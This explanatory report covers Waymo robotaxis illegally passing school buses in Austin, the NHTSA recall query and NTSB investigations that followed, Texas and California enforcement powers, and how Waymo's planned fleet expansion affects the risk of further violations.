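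Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has publicly explained why the car passed the bus. News Radio KLBJ's *NTSB Looking Into Another Report of Waymo Taxi Illegally Passing AISD Bus* mentions the remote assistant's wrong answer in January, but there is no evidence yet that a remote assistant was involved in the March incident. Investigators should be able to settle that quickly from Waymo's logs. The company said only that it cared deeply about road safety and would keep working with the district and the NTSB.

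Waymo's record in Austin had still improved a great deal. Its cars were driving roughly 400,000 miles a week there, or about 4 million in the ten weeks after 14 January. At the rate before the fix, they would have illegally passed about 20 school buses over that distance, but the only known violation is the one on 25 March. After that violation, Waymo could reasonably claim only that violations had become rare, not that one of its winter software changes had ended them.

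The two radio stations also reported problems with Waymo cars at Austin's railroad crossings that spring. Talk1370 said cars had driven past lowered crossing arms and that the NTSB was reviewing this too, while KLBJ described cars stopping beyond the gates. A crossing arm, like a school bus's stop arm, appears for a minute or so and should override whatever else the car is doing, but the cause of the crossing problems may be quite different.

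### Improvements that Waymo has not described

In November 2026 Waymo said it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses," according to Bot Mutiny. The company did not say whether it had changed the software, the way remote agents answer questions about buses, or the routes its cars take near bus stops.

Remote assistance is the most important of these, because the public still doesn't know whether one agent's wrong answer could again lead a car to pass a school bus loading children, as it did in January. NTSB rules limit what Waymo can release about that incident, which may be why the company has said so little.

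Waymo's other recalls in 2026 included one in April of nearly 3,800 cars over flooded roads (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*) and one in June over the risk of driving in construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company restricted its cars' freeway driving while it developed the construction-zone remedy, according to NHTSA.

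Waymo was therefore willing to narrow its operational design domain when it had no fix ready, though it had refused to do so for school buses, where it believed its software update was good enough.

### The rest of the school year and the next one

Austin ISD does not appear to have published a count of Waymo violations for the rest of the spring or for the school year that began in August 2026. Coverage in November still gave the district's total as 19, a figure from a letter the district wrote a year earlier. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets in early March, and the violation on 25 March brings the known total to at least 26.

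The best available evidence for the later months is Waymo's own statement, which isn't limited to Austin, that it has "received no citations since March." This is consistent with the 25 March violation if "since March" means after the end of that month. Austin ISD issues the tickets, so it could easily contradict Waymo if the claim were false.

Austin had about 20 weeks of school between 25 March and 9 November. Before the fix, Waymo's cars there had averaged 1.5 violations a week, a rate that would have produced about 30 in that time. If the district's cameras and reviewers worked as before, the drop to none can't be luck.

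The clean record over those 20 weeks is encouraging but doesn't rule out an occasional failure. If the cars still illegally passed a school bus once every ten weeks, as they had between mid-January and late March, they would average about two violations in 20 weeks, but would have none about one time in seven.

### Recall query RQ26006

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 and announced it the following Monday. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The December recall covered 172 more vehicles, and Waymo may have since retired some of those cars.

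*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. That implies a fleet of about 3,900. The remaining thousand or so presumably use a newer generation of the system, and the query does not cover how they behave around school buses.

NHTSA wrote in its opening document, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses with red lights flashing or a stop arm out. It found that "a majority" of the incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy. The agency plans to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents.

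Whether the remedy was adequate depends partly on what counts as the defect. Waymo blamed software that wrongly treated a stopped car as being in a bus's way. If the November update corrected that error, Waymo could argue that the remedy worked and that any later violation had a different cause.

But in the recall report, published by NHTSA, Waymo described the defect as a behavior. Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus "would proceed again" before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. The car on East Oltorf Street did this on 12 January, although a remote agent's answer prompted it. By that description, the remedy did not fully work, even if the original fault was fixed. Waymo has some room to argue otherwise, because it wrote that the behavior occurred "in certain circumstances."

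NHTSA closed PE25013, its original school bus investigation, in favor of the query. That investigation had lasted nearly 13 months, compared with a target of eight. The agency is still pursuing the same incidents under the new number, so the closure did not clear Waymo.

NHTSA can close the query if it is satisfied with the remedy, or press for a new or expanded recall if the fix fell short. A new recall might not change how the cars drive, because Waymo may already have installed whatever stopped the citations. But it would require Waymo to publicly describe the remaining defect and its remedy, which the company has not done for any school bus problem since December 2025. NHTSA's eight-month target for a recall query would put a decision in July 2027.

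Waymo said it would answer NHTSA's questions. According to St-Pierre, it also favored more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to self-driving software that companies can update over time. Waymo has a point, because the update under review is a year old, the cars have had many changes since, and drivers and parents mainly need to know how the current software behaves.

The recall process is still useful for software, though, because without it a company could repeatedly fix dangerous behavior and never tell the public what had been wrong. Peña told senators in February that Waymo had already made many changes to improve its cars' behavior around school buses. If any of those changes corrected a separate safety defect, Waymo arguably should have reported that defect within five working days, as it would have to for a faulty brake.

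### Most incidents after the fix, but no citations since March

NHTSA's finding and Waymo's statement can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The simplest explanation is that the agency counted incidents from 17 November 2025, while Waymo's clean record starts more than four months later. All of the later incidents could have happened in between, as the seven known ones in Austin did.

Seven later incidents are too few to be a majority, however. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 violations by mid-November 2025, so if NHTSA counted all of those, it must know of at least 26 later ones. Atlanta's total eventually rose from six to nine. Even if all three additional violations came after the fix, at least 16 of the later incidents have never become public.

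NHTSA may have counted the earlier violations differently. Bot Mutiny found that the agency's summary lists only eight citations from Austin ISD, in a category for "other" incidents, and that the number Waymo reported is confidential. The eight may be mostly later violations, and Waymo's figure may include the earlier ones, but nobody outside the agency and the company can check.

Some incidents after March likely went unpublicized, because Waymo's cars could have passed more school buses without being cited. A citation requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, and many districts have fewer cameras than Austin. In California, one of Waymo's largest markets, police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation until July 2026. In December 2025, NHTSA had asked Waymo to report every time one of its cars passed a loading bus, ticketed or not.

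Waymo probably knows whether its cars have illegally passed a school bus since March. It found the first known case of the recalled fault through its own monitoring, so it should be able to count at least some violations that nobody else noticed. But its statement was about citations, and it did not make the much stronger claim that there had been no violations.

NHTSA's finding is also limited as evidence about the November update, because Waymo's cars drove much farther after it. They covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with probably 20 to 30 million in the nine weeks between the faulty software reaching most of the fleet and the end of the update. Even if violations per mile had fallen by two thirds, most of the incidents could still have come after the update. The finding is good evidence that the update did not end the problem, but not that it had no effect.

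### Federal investigations and fines

By December 2026 neither agency had announced a final conclusion about either case.

| Investigation | Subject | Opened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA PE25013 | School buses | 17 October 2025 | Closed in November 2026 in favor of RQ26006 |
| NHTSA RQ26006 | Adequacy of the school bus recall | 6 November 2026 | Open |
| NHTSA PE26001 | Santa Monica collision | 28 January 2026 | Apparently open, with no reported outcome |
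| NTSB HWY26FH007 | School buses in Austin | 23 January 2026 | Ongoing, with no probable cause determined |
| NTSB HWY26FH008 | Santa Monica collision | January 2026 | Apparently ongoing, with no probable cause reported |

The evaluation of the Santa Monica collision ran past its eight-month target in late September. Claims Journal mentioned the collision investigation in a November report on the recall query but gave no result.

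NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated in April, lists both Waymo cases as ongoing. Neither is late by the agency's usual standards, since Koopman expected the school bus report to take 12 to 24 months, which means it would be finished between January 2027 and January 2028.

The reports could cover more than Waymo's technology. After a self-driving test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB examined the technology, the company's safety culture, and state and federal policy. A similar scope in Austin would include Waymo's refusal to pause and the state's inability to force it to do so.

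The only known penalties for the school bus violations are Austin ISD's tickets. The district had issued 25 by early March, at $300 each. The total of $7,500 could hardly influence a company that had just raised $16 billion.

The district had said more than once that it was considering legal action, but Claims Journal and Bot Mutiny mention no lawsuit by the district or over the girl's injuries in their accounts of the query. A private settlement with the girl's family might never become public.

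### What Texas can now do

On 28 May 2026, two months after the last known violation in Austin, TxDMV gained the power to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization that every commercial operator of driverless cars needs to operate in Texas. The public can also submit safety complaints online, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Police still enforce traffic law.

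The power to restrict an authorization could have been useful in Austin. A restriction might keep cars out of service during school bus hours, as the district wanted, while letting them operate the rest of the day.

But TxDMV sets a high threshold for using these powers. A car must be in unsafe operational condition and endanger the public, which means that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The Texas penal code defines serious bodily injury roughly as an injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, or causes lasting disfigurement or impairment. The minor injuries in Santa Monica would fall well short of that.

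Illegally passing a school bus might not qualify either. A single pass is very unlikely to injure a child, so the department would have to decide that a pattern of violations made serious injury likely. It could reasonably decide that about a fleet that kept passing buses for months, but it has said it is unlikely to act on cases below the threshold.

The company also gets a chance to correct the problem before the department acts. In November 2025, Waymo could have cited its completed software update and certified that it had corrected its operations. The department might then have taken no action until further violations showed that the correction was incomplete. If the department did act, Waymo could ask for a review and then a hearing, and would automatically get its authorization back if the hearing was not held within 60 days.

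No TxDMV action against Waymo over school buses is publicly known. If Waymo's cars have received no citations since March, the department would have had little recent evidence to act on.

### California's notices to driverless cars

Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when they see the car commit an apparent traffic violation, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). They can also tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. The DMV developed the rule "to address the gap in how moving violations are handled," its spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the Miami Herald.

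Manufacturers must report the notices to the DMV, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. This could matter more than a $300 ticket because the DMV can suspend a company's permit. In Austin, the district sent the tickets to Waymo, and no state regulator with power over the company had to see them. A regulator that received every notice could spot a pattern sooner.

The rule was not yet in force at the time of the Santa Monica collision, and it probably would not have applied anyway. The car was under the speed limit where it hit the girl, and no officer is known to have seen it drive through the 15 mph zone just before.

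It is also unclear whether police have sent Waymo any notices about school buses since July. If Waymo counts notices as citations, its November statement means that police have sent none. St-Pierre wrote in November that Waymo was operating mainly in Texas and California, so neither state has taken the fleet off the road.

### Plans for 20,000 cars

Waymo kept expanding throughout the investigations. It began carrying passengers in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on 24 February, at first in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). When the Texas authorization rules took effect in May, Waymo had 577 cars registered in the state and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). In October, Claims Journal cited reports that Waymo planned to increase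 its fleet fivefold, to 20,000.

In a fleet that size, even a rare failure could happen regularly. Waymo's cars in Austin had one known violation between mid-January and early November, over roughly 12 million miles driven in school weeks. In February, Waymo's average car drove about 1,300 miles a week, so 20,000 cars would drive about 26 million. At Austin's recent rate, they would illegally pass about two school buses in a typical school week. This estimate is based on a single violation, so it could be several times too high or too low, and it leaves out any violations the cameras missed.

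The 2,895 cars in NHTSA's query would be about one in seven of that fleet. If the newer cars use different software around school buses, the agency's conclusions about the recall may not apply to them.
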